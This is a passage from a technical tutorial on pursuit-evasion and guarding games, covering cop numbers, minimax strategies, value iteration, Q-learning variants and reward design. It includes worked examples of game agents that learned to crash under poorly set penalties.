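On the open 5 × 5 board, the labelling stops almost immediately. With no target, there are 600 ordered pairs of different cells and 1,200 non-terminal states. Layer 1 contains the states in which the pursuer moves next and the evader is in a neighbouring cell. The board has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells, and the pursuer can be in either cell of a pair, so the layer has 80 states.

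Layer 2 is empty. It would contain the states in which it is the evader's turn and the pursuer could catch it whether it moved or stayed where it was. But if the evader is in the corner at (1, 1) and the pursuer is next to it at (1, 2), the evader can step to (2, 1), which is two moves from the pursuer. Away from the corners, the evader has more ways out. Because layer 2 is empty, no further layers can form, so the evader survives forever from the other 1,120 states. The evader that dodges around a 2 × 2 block repeats this kind of escape.

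A node is *dominated* if some other node is next to it and also next to, or the same as, each of its neighbours. An evader on a dominated node cannot escape a pursuer on the dominating one. Quilliot and, independently, Nowakowski and Winkler showed that a graph is cop-win exactly when dominated nodes can be removed one at a time until a single node is left. In the corridor, cell 2 dominates cell 1. Once cell 1 is removed, cell 3 dominates cell 2, and so on to the end. The open grid has no dominated cells, so the removal cannot start.

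Two pursuers are enough to catch the evader on any grid. *The capture time of grids* (Mehrabian, 2010) proves that on an m × n grid, two pursuers starting from the best cells need ⌊(m + n)/2⌋ − 1 rounds to catch a perfect evader, where the brackets mean rounding down. On the 5 × 5 board, that is four rounds. The pursuers start side by side near the centre and close in together, so the evader cannot slip past them in either direction.

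Small changes to the rules can change the cop number. If the agents can also move diagonally, the cell (2, 2) dominates the corner (1, 1), and the removal can proceed until one cell remains, so one pursuer always wins. A maze of corridors without loops is also cop-win. On an open board without diagonal moves, a lone pursuer cannot force a capture, so a researcher who trains one should expect the capture rate to fall as the evader improves, however much the pursuer trains. The low rate is not evidence that the learning algorithm is poor.

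### When both agents move at once

In the turn-based game, the player to move knows where the opponent is and can choose the best reply. If both agents move at the same time, each has to choose without knowing the other's move, and there may be no single best choice.

Suppose an intruder is one step from two exits and the guard has time to cover only one of them. The left exit is always open. The right exit has a door that jams half the time. An intruder that chooses the exit the guard is covering gets caught. Its chances of success are:

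| | Guard covers left | Guard covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Intruder goes right | 0.5 | 0 |

An opponent that knows a player's fixed choice can exploit it. If the guard always covers the left exit, the intruder goes right and succeeds half the time. If the guard always covers the right exit, the intruder goes left and always succeeds. The guard's best fixed choice is therefore the left exit, which limits the intruder's chance of success to 0.5. If the intruder always uses the same exit, the guard covers that exit and catches it every time, so no fixed choice guarantees the intruder any chance of success.

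Both do better by choosing at random. Let the intruder go left with probability p. If the guard covers left, the intruder succeeds only by going right, with a chance of 0.5(1 − p). If the guard covers right, the intruder succeeds only by going left, with a chance of p. The intruder can count only on the smaller of the two numbers. Raising p increases one and lowers the other, so the smaller is largest when they are equal:

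0.5(1 − p) = p, so p = 1/3

The intruder then succeeds with probability 1/3 whatever the guard does.

Now let the guard cover left with probability q. An intruder that goes left succeeds with a chance of 1 − q, and one that goes right with a chance of 0.5q. The guard wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which again happens when they are equal:

1 − q = 0.5q, so q = 2/3

The intruder can guarantee itself a success rate of at least 1/3, and the guard can prevent any intruder from doing better. This makes 1/3 the *minimax value* of the game, the best result that each player can guarantee against the strongest opponent. Every finite game of this kind has such a value if one player's gain is the other's loss.

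The intruder goes to the worse exit two times in three, which is reasonable because the guard spends most of its time on the better one. Being unpredictable is not enough for the guard. If it covers each exit half the time, an intruder that always goes left succeeds half the time, so the guard does no better than if it always covered the left.

The example also shows how a test can mislead. Suppose a researcher tests two guards against an intruder that picks an exit by coin toss. A guard that always covers the left exit fails only when the intruder goes right and the door opens, which happens 25% of the time. The minimax guard fails 33% of the time. The predictable guard scores better, although an intruder that learned the guard's habit would succeed half the time. A 33% breach rate is also not in itself a sign of bad play, because no guard in this game can guarantee a rate below a third.

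With more than two moves, the computer finds the probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear limits. Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, use it for pursuit games with exits. Let Q(a, b) be the result for the maximizing player when it chooses move a and the opponent chooses b. The program looks for the probabilities π(a) that make v as large as possible while satisfying

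Σₐ π(a) Q(a, b) ≥ v for every move b

On the 5 × 5 board, there are only six unknowns for each position pair, the five probabilities and v.

### Shapley's value iteration

The two-exit game lasts one step. In a pursuit, each joint action leads to another position where the players choose again, so the entries of one matrix depend on the values of others. Shapley introduced this kind of game, called a stochastic game. Kroupa describes it as a generalization of two simpler models. A stochastic game with only one state is a repeated matrix game, and one in which the opponent has only one action is a Markov decision process.

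Shapley's method starts with a guess for the value of every state, which can be zero everywhere. For each state, the computer then fills in a matrix with the immediate reward of each joint action plus the discounted value of what follows, solves that matrix as in the two-exit game, and records the result as the state's new value. It repeats this for all the states, using the new values each time. In a formula:

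Vₙ₊₁(s) = val [ R(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) Vₙ(s′) ]

V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on are the successive estimates. R is the reward when the players choose a and b in state s, P gives the probability of each next state s′, γ is the discount factor, and "val" is the minimax value of the matrix with a row for each a and a column for each b.

The two-exit game becomes a stochastic game if, when the door on the right jams, the intruder steps back and both agents choose again. Let γ be 0.9. An intruder that goes right while the guard covers left has an immediate 0.5 chance of success and, if the door jams, another attempt worth 0.9V. The matrix entry for this pair of choices therefore changes from 0.5 to c = 0.5 + 0.45V. The same calculation as before gives the matrix a value of c/(1 + c).

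Starting from V = 0, the values are 0.333, 0.394, 0.404, 0.405 and 0.406, and settle at about 0.4057. The right exit is now more dangerous, so the guard covers the left one 59% of the time instead of 67%.

Raghavan notes that Shapley's original games had a chance of stopping at every step instead of a discount, and that the two are mathematically equivalent. We can therefore read 0.4057 as the probability of a breach when each new attempt has a 10% chance of being called off.

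The values converge because each round of updates shrinks the error. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state. The matrices built from them differ by at most γd in any entry, because the estimates affect each entry only through an average multiplied by γ. A player that uses the same probabilities in both matrices can therefore guarantee itself results that differ by at most γd, so the minimax values also differ by at most γd. Such an update is called a *contraction*. Only one set of values stays unchanged under it, and repeated updates converge to that set from any starting guess.

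This also bounds the error after any number of rounds. On the 5 × 5 board, the rewards for winning and losing are +1 and −1, so a starting guess of zero is wrong by at most 1. With γ = 0.9, the error after n rounds is at most 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds. The computer solves 576 small matrix games per round, or about 25,000 in total.

Other methods can be faster than Shapley's. Hoffman and Karp's method finds the opponent's best mixture in each matrix, then solves the whole Markov decision process of playing against it. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method fixes both players' mixtures and computes their long-run result. Raghavan reports experiments by Breton on random games with 15 states and 15 actions in each state. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method was the fastest in these experiments whenever it converged, but unlike Shapley's, it does not always converge.

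In the corridor, the computer finishes after five layers with the complete answer. When players move simultaneously, solving a game "exactly" by value iteration has a weaker meaning. It means getting as close to the true value as the researcher likes, with a known limit on the error. For example, the value of the repeated two-exit game is (√89 − 7)/6, which is irrational. Every number in the rules is a simple fraction, so no finite series of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can produce that value. Raghavan gives another two-state game with an irrational value, and points out that this cannot happen in games where only one player has a choice in each state, which include all turn-based games.

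Without a discount, this limit disappears. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* considers games in which one player tries to reach a goal and chance affects some of the moves. The estimates start at zero and rise towards the true probability of reaching the goal, but they may never equal it and can rise arbitrarily slowly. A programmer who stops when the estimates barely change may therefore stop far too early.

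If the estimates in a guarding game are the intruder's chances of getting in, stopping early makes the target look safer than it is. In the repeated two-exit game, the first round gives a breach probability of 33%, while the true figure is almost 41%. To limit this error, *bounded* value iteration also computes an upper estimate and stops only when the lower and upper estimates are close.

### How much simultaneous moves change

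Konstantinidis and Kehagias compared turn-based and simultaneous pursuit games in *Simultaneously Moving Cops and Robbers* (2015). In their simultaneous version, an attempt by two players to swap cells counts as a capture. Each update takes more computation when moves are simultaneous, because the computer has to solve a matrix game instead of taking a minimum or maximum.

On some boards, such as a corridor of five cells, the best strategy is the same whether the players take turns or move simultaneously. The pursuer should always step towards the evader, and neither side gains by choosing at random. But on a triangle of three connected nodes, a pursuer that moves second sees where the evader has gone and catches it at once. If they move simultaneously, each does best to choose at random between the two nodes it is not on, and capture takes two rounds on average. On one ten-node graph, a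 turn-based chase with perfect play lasts at most seven rounds if the pursuer chooses its starting node well. For the simultaneous game on the same graph, Konstantinidis and Kehagias found a starting position from which the expected capture time was about 18.8 rounds. Value iteration took 90 iterations to come within 0.01 of the true values.

Konstantinidis and Kehagias prove that a graph's cop number, the number of pursuers needed to win, is the same in the turn-based and simultaneous games, if a win in the simultaneous game means a capture with probability one. Suppose a pursuer can win the turn-based game in T rounds. In the simultaneous game, it can guess the evader's next move and act as if the guess were right. On a graph of n nodes, it guesses correctly T times in a row with a probability of at least (1/n)^T. That may be tiny, but the pursuer can keep trying, so the probability that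 it never succeeds is zero.

On the open grid, a lone pursuer has no such winning plan. Because no cell is dominated, the evader can always move to a cell that the pursuer cannot reach on the same step, so guessing does not help. A perfect evader whose only goal is to stay free is never caught, even if it starts next to the pursuer. In a guarding game, however, the intruder may have to enter a cell that the guard could also enter in order to reach the target, and a lucky guess can then catch it. A guard's captures on an open board therefore depend on how much risk the intruder takes, as well as on the guard's skill.

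Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, adapted the backward method to simultaneous moves on graphs without exits. Their algorithm works outwards from the captures and handles each state at most once, so it avoids the repeated rounds of value iteration. The result is exact if the game has an equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random. This holds on a tree, for example, if the pursuer wins by getting next to the evader. With exits, the game can end in either side's favour, and Lu and colleagues use an approximate rule that assigns pursuers to exits. One obstacle to an exact version is that both players may need to choose at random, as they do in the two-exit game.

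Adding agents makes the tables grow quickly. A second guard on the 5 × 5 board raises the number of position combinations from 625 to 25³ = 15,625, and the number of table entries from 15,625 to almost 2 million. Three guards and two intruders give about 9.8 million combinations and 30 billion entries.

Kumar and colleagues therefore solve only the small games exactly, those with one or two pursuers against one evader, and use them as building blocks. Three pursuers and two evaders can split into a one-against-one game and a two-against-one game in six ways. For each split, adding the values from the two tables gives an estimate of the full game's value. The sum is not exact because it leaves out any cooperation between pursuers in different groups. A search during play uses the small games' policies and values to decide which joint moves to examine.

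## How does an agent learn the table, and when is a table not enough?

An agent that does not know the rules of a game can still fill in a table by playing it. Tan's hunters did this with Q-learning, a method Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

### One step of Q-learning

Let Q(s, a) be the guard's estimate of its return if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. When the guard takes the action, it receives a reward r and sees the next state s′. It then updates one entry of the table:

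Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The number in square brackets is a new sample of the action's value, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards it.

On the 5 × 5 board without the 20-step limit, the table has 625 × 5 = 3,125 entries. Suppose the guard is at (3, 4) and the intruder at (3, 2). The guard stays, the intruder steps up to (3, 3), and the guard gets no reward. The old estimate for staying is 0.2, the best estimate in the new state is 0.5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The sample is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.225.

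The reward for a catch spreads slowly to the entries for earlier moves. If every entry starts at zero, the first catch changes only the entry for the last move, from 0 to 0.1. The entry for the move before it doesn't change until the guard next makes that move in the same situation, and then it rises only to 0.009.

Against an intruder with a fixed policy, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if two conditions hold. The guard must keep trying every action in every state, which it can do by moving at random on a small share of steps. The learning rate must also shrink at the right speed. *Lecture 11b* (Poupart, 2025), a university lecture on learning with several agents, gives the usual requirement that the learning rates have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the guard correct any starting guess, and the finite sum of squares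 makes the effects of chance die out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit to an entry satisfies both.

The proof depends on the intruder's policy staying fixed. Each move from a given state then leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, so the samples average out to the update that value iteration would calculate from the rules. With a discount, that update is a contraction.

### When the intruder also learns

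If the intruder changes its policy, the guard's old samples no longer reflect how the intruder behaves. Suppose the guard covers the left side 900 times and wins each time, so its estimate for covering the left is 1. The intruder then switches to the right. With a learning rate of 1/n, the estimate is still 0.8 after 100 losses in a row. With a constant rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall below zero after seven losses, but it would keep fluctuating against an intruder that moves partly at random. The shrinking rate that guarantees convergence against a fixed intruder also makes the guard slow to adapt when the intruder's policy changes.

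When both agents use ordinary Q-learning, each keeps adapting to the other's latest behavior, and there is no general guarantee that either will settle. Some newer methods are guaranteed to converge for two players with opposed interests. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents learning rules that converge in such games without coordination between the agents. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence to an approximate equilibrium for agents that learn from their payoffs alone, with an error proportional to how often they explore. These results apply to agents that follow the prescribed rules, and a real intruder may not follow them.

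Another approach is to model the opponent. In *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026), the agent counts what its adversary has done in each state and plans against the resulting probabilities. It starts with an imaginary count of one for each move. If an intruder with five possible moves has gone left on 7 of 10 visits to a state, the agent estimates the probability of it going left next time as (7 + 1)/(10 + 5), or about 53%. The agent did better than Q-learning in a coin-collecting game, even when it had to learn the rules. But Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that each new observation changes its estimates less as the counts grow, which makes it less able to adapt to a sudden change late in learning.

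### Minimax-Q and grid soccer

A guard can also prepare for the worst opponent instead of predicting the present one. This is the idea of *minimax-Q*, which appeared in 1994 in Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The table now has an entry for every pair of moves, a by the agent and o by the opponent:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γV(s′) ]

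The agent uses linear programming to compute V(s′), the minimax value of the matrix of estimates in the next state. Minimax-Q is in effect Shapley's value iteration, except that it uses the agent's experience instead of the game's rules.

Littman tested it on a two-player soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. Taking the ball into the correct goal scores a point and resets the board. Both players choose their moves at the same time. A player that tries to enter the other's cell stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball, so the best defence is to stand where the attacker wants to go. A defender can indefinitely block an attacker that always makes the same choice in the same position, so a good attacker has to be unpredictable.

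Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. One of each pair practised against a player that moved at random, and the other against a second learner of the same kind. All four then played a random player and a hand-built policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Finally, Littman froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner, the *challenger*, specifically to beat it. The percentages of completed games that each policy won were:

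| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q trained against random player | Minimax-Q trained against learner | Q-learning trained against random player | Q-learning trained against learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-built policy | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The four policies performed about equally against the random player. One of the Q-learners did best by a wide margin against the hand-built policy, but Littman found that this Q-learner had by luck learned a perfect defence against that opponent. Neither Q-learner scored against its challenger, because both had learned deterministic attacks, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

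For a safety test of a guard, the number of goals conceded would matter more than the percentage of games won. In 100,000 steps, the Q-learner trained against another learner completed 1,200 games against its challenger and lost them all. The better minimax-Q policy completed 4,400 and lost about 2,750. The Q-learner therefore scored no goals but conceded fewer than half as many as the minimax-Q policy, perhaps because a blocked attacker that keeps the ball also stops its opponent from scoring.

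The game is fair, so a true minimax policy would break even with any challenger. The minimax-Q policies fell short because they had not finished learning. A million steps spread evenly over the table's roughly 19,000 entries would give each just over 50 visits, but many positions are rare and get fewer.

In 1994, Littman could not prove that minimax-Q converges. The proof came later, through work with Csaba Szepesvári that Littman describes in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. Bowling and Veloso (2000) explain in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that minimax-Q is guaranteed to converge even if the opponent never settles on a policy, as long as the opponent keeps trying all of its moves.

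That condition is harder to meet than the one for Q-learning, because the guard can explore its own moves but not the intruder's. Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can learn less from a perfect opponent that never makes some moves than from a random one. They also found that untried entries slow learning. If these entries start at zero, the minimax calculation treats each untried reply as one that might stop the agent, so a winning move gets no credit until the opponent has tried every reply and failed. They reduced the problem by giving an untried entry the lowest value found so far for the agent's move.

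Uther and Veloso let both players continue learning throughout 100,000 games of soccer on a hexagonal grid. Q-learning improved much faster, and minimax-Q never quite caught up. The constant updates kept changing the Q-learner's moves, which made it unpredictable without explicit randomization. This advantage disappears if learning stops, so we can infer little from the result about a guard whose policy the designer freezes before use. Littman noted in 1994 that continued learning also carries a risk, because an opponent could lead the agent into learning a poor policy and then exploit it.

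### Nash-Q when interests are not opposed

Minimax-Q assumes that whatever one player gains, the other loses. This fails if both want to avoid a collision. Suppose two guards meet at a gap one cell wide, and each can go or wait. The first number in each cell is guard A's reward and the second is guard B's:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −5, −5 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

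If one guard goes and the other waits, neither can gain by changing only its own move, so this is an equilibrium whichever guard goes. In a third equilibrium, each guard goes with probability 1/4. The guards need to choose the same equilibrium, because they collide if each picks the one in which it goes first.

*Nash-Q* extends minimax-Q to general-sum games. Each agent keeps a table of values for every agent, itself included. In each state, it calculates an equilibrium of the game that the tables define and uses the equilibrium payoffs where minimax-Q uses the minimax value. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published the method in 1998 with a proof of convergence. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the proof, gave a counterexample and proposed stronger assumptions.

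The known guarantee requires the usual exploration and learning rates, plus a condition on the matrix games that arise while the agents learn. Either every game has a joint action that gives each agent its highest possible payoff, or every game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent gets a lower payoff if another departs from it. The game at the gap has neither, because the guards have different best outcomes and at every equilibrium a guard can do worse if the other goes instead of waiting.

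Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, object that a designer can hardly check this condition in advance, because it concerns the estimates at every stage of learning. They add that natural examples are hard to find outside the two easy cases, games of pure conflict and games in which all agents share a payoff.

The condition guarantees convergence, but Nash-Q can also converge without it. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested the method on two grid games that violated the condition. Learning always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Nash-Q agents were still more likely than ordinary Q-learners to find a pair of paths that was best for both.

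### Exploitability

Littman's challengers measured how much a frozen policy could lose to an opponent that had studied it. The general measure is *exploitability*, the most that any one player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If uᵢ(σ) is player i's expected result when the players use the policies σ, then

exploitability(σ) = maxᵢ max over σᵢ′ of [ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

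Here σᵢ′ is any other policy for player i, and σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. If exploitability is zero, the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-exit game, the right exit has a door that jams half the time. A guard trained against an intruder that always goes left learns to cover the left exit and never lets this intruder through. The guard can't gain by changing its policy, but the intruder could raise its success rate from 0 to 0.5 by going right, so the exploitability of the trained pair is 0.5. If both players use their minimax policies, the exploitability is zero and the breach rate is 1/3, which means the trained guard is easier to beat than the minimax guard despite its perfect record in training.

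On a small board with known rules, a computer can find the best reply to a frozen guard exactly, because the guard is then part of the intruder's environment. In larger games, researchers train a challenger, as Littman did, or search for a better policy within a fixed budget, as Adalat and colleagues do. A win for the challenger shows that the guard has a weakness, but a loss could mean either that the guard is strong or that the challenger didn't train long enough. The definition also considers one player at a time, so it leaves out what two intruders could gain by changing their plans together.

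### Q-learning when players take turns

Turn-based games avoid much of this difficulty, because no player has to guess a simultaneous move. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, use a table with one entry for each state and each action of the player to move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r ± max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sign is plus if the same player moves next and minus if the turn passes, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the guard is in cell 3, the intruder is in cell 4, and it is the intruder's turn. Stepping onto the target earns the intruder 1, so the entry for that move becomes 1. One move earlier, the guard stepped right from cell 2. The best entry in the resulting state is 1, but it belongs to the intruder, so the guard's entry for stepping right becomes −1.

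If the game has no chance events and always ends, the learning rate can be 1, because there are no random outcomes to average. Anderson and colleagues prove that the table then becomes exactly right after a finite number of updates, if it starts at zero and the players keep trying every move. The entries for the last moves become correct first, then those for the moves before them, and so on back to the start. This result applies to the corridor if it has a step limit and the state includes the step count.

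A large game has too many states for an agent to try them all. Gaps in the table do not hurt an agent acting alone if its policy never takes it into the unexplored states, but in a game the opponent can take it there. If the guard on the 5 × 5 board trains against an intruder that never enters the two right-hand columns, it never sees 250 of the 625 position pairs. Its table may show a high return from the starting position, but an intruder that comes up the right side leads the guard into states where every entry is still zero.

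Anderson and colleagues observed this problem in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, using a scenario with about a billion states. They tested each side against 16 hand-written policies. Red did worse against some of them than its table predicted, while blue's predictions happened to hold.

They then added the 16 policies to the training, so that each side played in turn against them and against the other side's current best policy. Training stopped only when the set of visited states stopped growing and the table stopped changing. This took about 500,000 episodes, or roughly 20 minutes at the reported speed, and covered only a small fraction of the states. Afterwards, neither side did worse against any of the 16 than its table predicted, but the guarantee does not cover other policies.

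### Where tables run out

On a 7 × 7 board, each agent can be in 49 cells. With five moves per agent, each extra agent multiplies the size of a table of joint actions by 245:

| Agents | Position combinations | Table entries | Memory at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,401 | 60,025 | 480 kilobytes |
| 3 | 117,649 | 14.7 million | 118 megabytes |
| 5 | 282,475,249 | 883 billion | 7 terabytes |

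With five agents, the main obstacle is time rather than memory, since seven terabytes fit on a few disks. At a million moves per second, visiting every entry once would take ten days, even if the agents never repeated an entry. Fifty visits to each entry would take almost a year and a half, and Littman's players averaged about that many without finishing learning. Treating identical guards as interchangeable makes the table smaller, but each additional agent still multiplies its size.

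The computation at each state grows too. Kumar and colleagues treat each team as a single player, so three pursuers with five moves each have 125 team moves, and two evaders have 25. Updating a state then means solving a 125-by-25 matrix game.

Hidden positions make a table harder to use, even on a small board. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) includes a pursuit game on a grid in which players see only their own position and remember their own history. A guard in this game cannot look up both positions because it knows only its own. If its table is indexed only by its own cell, the guard has to act the same way whether the intruder is on the left or the right.

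One remedy is to treat the whole history as the state. If the guard makes one of five moves on each step and then either hears the intruder or does not, each step has ten possible outcomes, so there are 10 billion possible histories after ten steps.

The other option is to track a *belief*, a probability for each cell where the intruder might be. If the intruder starts at (3, 1) and is equally likely to stay or to step left, right or up, each of the four cells has a probability of 1/4 after one step. If the guard then learns that (3, 2) is empty, the other three rise to 1/3. Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite table can list every belief. The calculation also assumes that the guard knows how the intruder chooses its moves, and in a game that choice depends on what the intruder believes about the guard. Minimax-Q has a further problem, because it uses the opponent's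 move to select which table entry to update, and the guard may not see that move.

Objectives that depend on history also enlarge the table. Suppose a guard must never collide, and the same pair of positions is worth 0.8 if it has not yet collided and 0 if it has. Unless the state includes a monitor that records collisions, both cases share one entry. If they are equally common, the entry settles near 0.4, which is wrong for both. When several agents have their own objectives, their monitor-state counts multiply. Five agents with three-state monitors would have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of monitor states, which would increase the table from 282 million position combinations to about 69 billion entries.

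### What neural networks gain and lose

A neural network replaces the table with a formula that takes a description of the state and produces an estimate for each action. The formula's adjustable numbers are called weights. With five agents on the 7 × 7 board, the input could have one number for each pair of agent and cell, 245 in all. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units and five outputs, one for each of a guard's moves, would have about 32,000 weights.

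All states share these weights, so an update after one position also changes the estimates for others. If the guard learns to step towards an intruder two cells to its left, it may respond sensibly to a similar position it has never seen. Uther and Veloso found a similar benefit with methods that group neighbouring states. These methods needed fewer games to learn than the tables did, although each update took much longer.

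The sharing also means that the convergence proofs no longer apply, because they rely on each entry changing separately. Suppose a formula with a single weight w estimates the value of one state as w and of the next state as 2w. No rewards follow, so both true values are zero. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.9, the sample for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update raises w. This also raises the estimate for the second state, which makes the next sample higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and passes 2,000 within 100 updates. Visiting the second state often enough would pull w back down. In a table, the first estimate could not keep growing this way, because updating it would leave the second unchanged.

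A designer can also count the visits to each entry of a table and see which positions the guard has never encountered. A network gives an estimate for every position without showing whether it is based on thousands of episodes or none. A guard that uses a network may play very well and still have weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find. For example, Go programs that use neural networks play at a superhuman level, yet researchers have beaten them with opponents trained to exploit their mistakes.

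## How do rewards change what the agents learn?

In a pursuit game, a small change in the rewards can turn a pursuer that chases into one that crashes on purpose.

### When crashing pays better than chasing

Suppose a pursuer receives −0.1 for every step, −1 for crashing into an obstacle, which ends the episode, and +10 for a capture. Crashing on the first step gives a return of −0.1 − 1 = −1.1. The step penalties in a 50-step chase total −5. If the chase ends in a capture with probability p and otherwise runs out of time, its expected undiscounted return is 10p − 5. This is better than −1.1 only if p is above 0.39, so a pursuer that catches the evader one time in three would get a higher return by crashing on the first step.

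With a step cost c, a crash penalty k, a capture reward R and a chase of T steps, the chase is worthwhile if

p > [c(T − 1) − k] / R

Changing one number at a time moves the threshold as follows:

| Number changed | Smaller value | Threshold | Larger value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost (0.1) | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| Crash penalty (1) | 0 | 0.49 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Capture reward (10) | 5 | 0.78 | 20 | 0.195 |
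| Length of chase (50) | 20 | 0.09 | 100 | 0.89 |

A larger capture reward lowers the threshold but never removes it, because a pursuer with no chance of a capture gains nothing from the increase. A crash penalty above 4.9 or a step penalty below about 0.02 removes it, because even a chase with no chance of a capture then brings a smaller total penalty than a crash.

The threshold is a little lower if successful chases end early. If captures take 20 steps on average and failed chases take 50, the pursuer needs to succeed only 30% of the time. The pursuer can also reconsider on every step, and the penalties it has already received don't affect which option is better from there. With 11 steps left, waiting for the time limit adds a penalty of 1.1, the same as crashing. A pursuer that gives up by crashing will therefore do so early, when most of the step penalties are still ahead.

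ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a real game in which a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for hitting a rock and 0.1 points per second. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch the sheep after more training.

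Both outcomes are consistent with the calculation. An unskilled wolf has a low p, so crashing is its better option. But a wolf that crashes at once gets little practice at chasing, which can keep p low. Whether it learns to chase well depends on how much it explores. The crashes therefore showed only that chasing was worse for the wolf at that stage, and chasing might still be better for a skilled wolf under the same rewards.

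A student project ran into a similar problem with Pac-Man. Perez reports in *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life* that the team penalized the agent for being caught by a ghost and for living too long. In the first test, Pac-Man sat still until it saw a ghost, then headed straight for it.

### How large should the penalty be?

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty for crashing, and *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) works out how large it has to be. In its simplest example, an agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or the goal in two, and each step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent's best policy is to enter it and end the episode. The safe route returns −2, so the penalty for entering the unsafe state must be greater than 2 to make the safe route better.

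For the general case, they give the size of the penalty as

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D is the longest expected length of an episode under any policy that is sure to end it. C measures how much control the agent has over its safety. It is 1 if the agent's moves always work as intended and falls towards 0 as they become more random. An agent on a slippery board therefore needs a larger penalty, since it may crash even when it tries not to. A small penalty could make crashing early look better than trying for a long time to avoid a crash.

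For the pursuer above, the reward per step ranges from −0.1 to 9.9, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and C is 1 if the pursuer fully controls whether it crashes. With these values, the formula gives a penalty of 500, about a hundred times the 4.9 that was enough in the calculation. The penalty is this large because it has to work for any rewards in that range, including a reward of 9.9 on every step.

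A penalty can also be too large. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties lengthened training on a small board with lava, where a quarter of the moves went astray. They therefore let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state.

The formula assumes one agent in an environment that does not learn. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested larger penalties with two learning agents. Each agent had to reach its own target on one of four grid maps while avoiding the other agent, and neither chased the other. An agent lost 1 point for a normal move and 10 for hitting a wall, and gained 100 for reaching its target. The penalty for a collision was 30 points in the basic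 version, and the researchers then varied it.

With independent Q-learning, raising the penalty for collisions did not guarantee an evaluation without them. It also made the agents take many more steps to reach their targets. On two of the maps, MIT and SUNY, the agents learned to give up on their targets.

This is the reverse of the wolf's problem. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, a 10% chance of colliding on the way cancels the whole reward for arriving, so an agent may do better by staying away. Independent Q-learners are especially prone to this because they use no information about each other. An agent that cannot tell whether the other agent is in a narrow passage can only learn the average penalty for using it. A larger collision penalty then makes the agent avoid the passage even when the passage is empty.

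ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried CQ-learning, in which an agent takes the other into account only in situations where the two have come into conflict. Collisions fell quickly even when the penalty for them was fairly low, but not to zero. In the comparison of methods, independent Q-learning averaged 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map and CQ-learning averaged 0.3. On the MIT map, however, independent Q-learning had no collisions and CQ-learning averaged 0.9.

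The agents still chose a random move 5% of the time during evaluation, which may have caused some of the remaining collisions. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a larger penalty is a poor substitute for information about the other agent. The researchers used a shield to block unsafe moves instead of relying on penalties.

### Rewarding capture, protection or closeness

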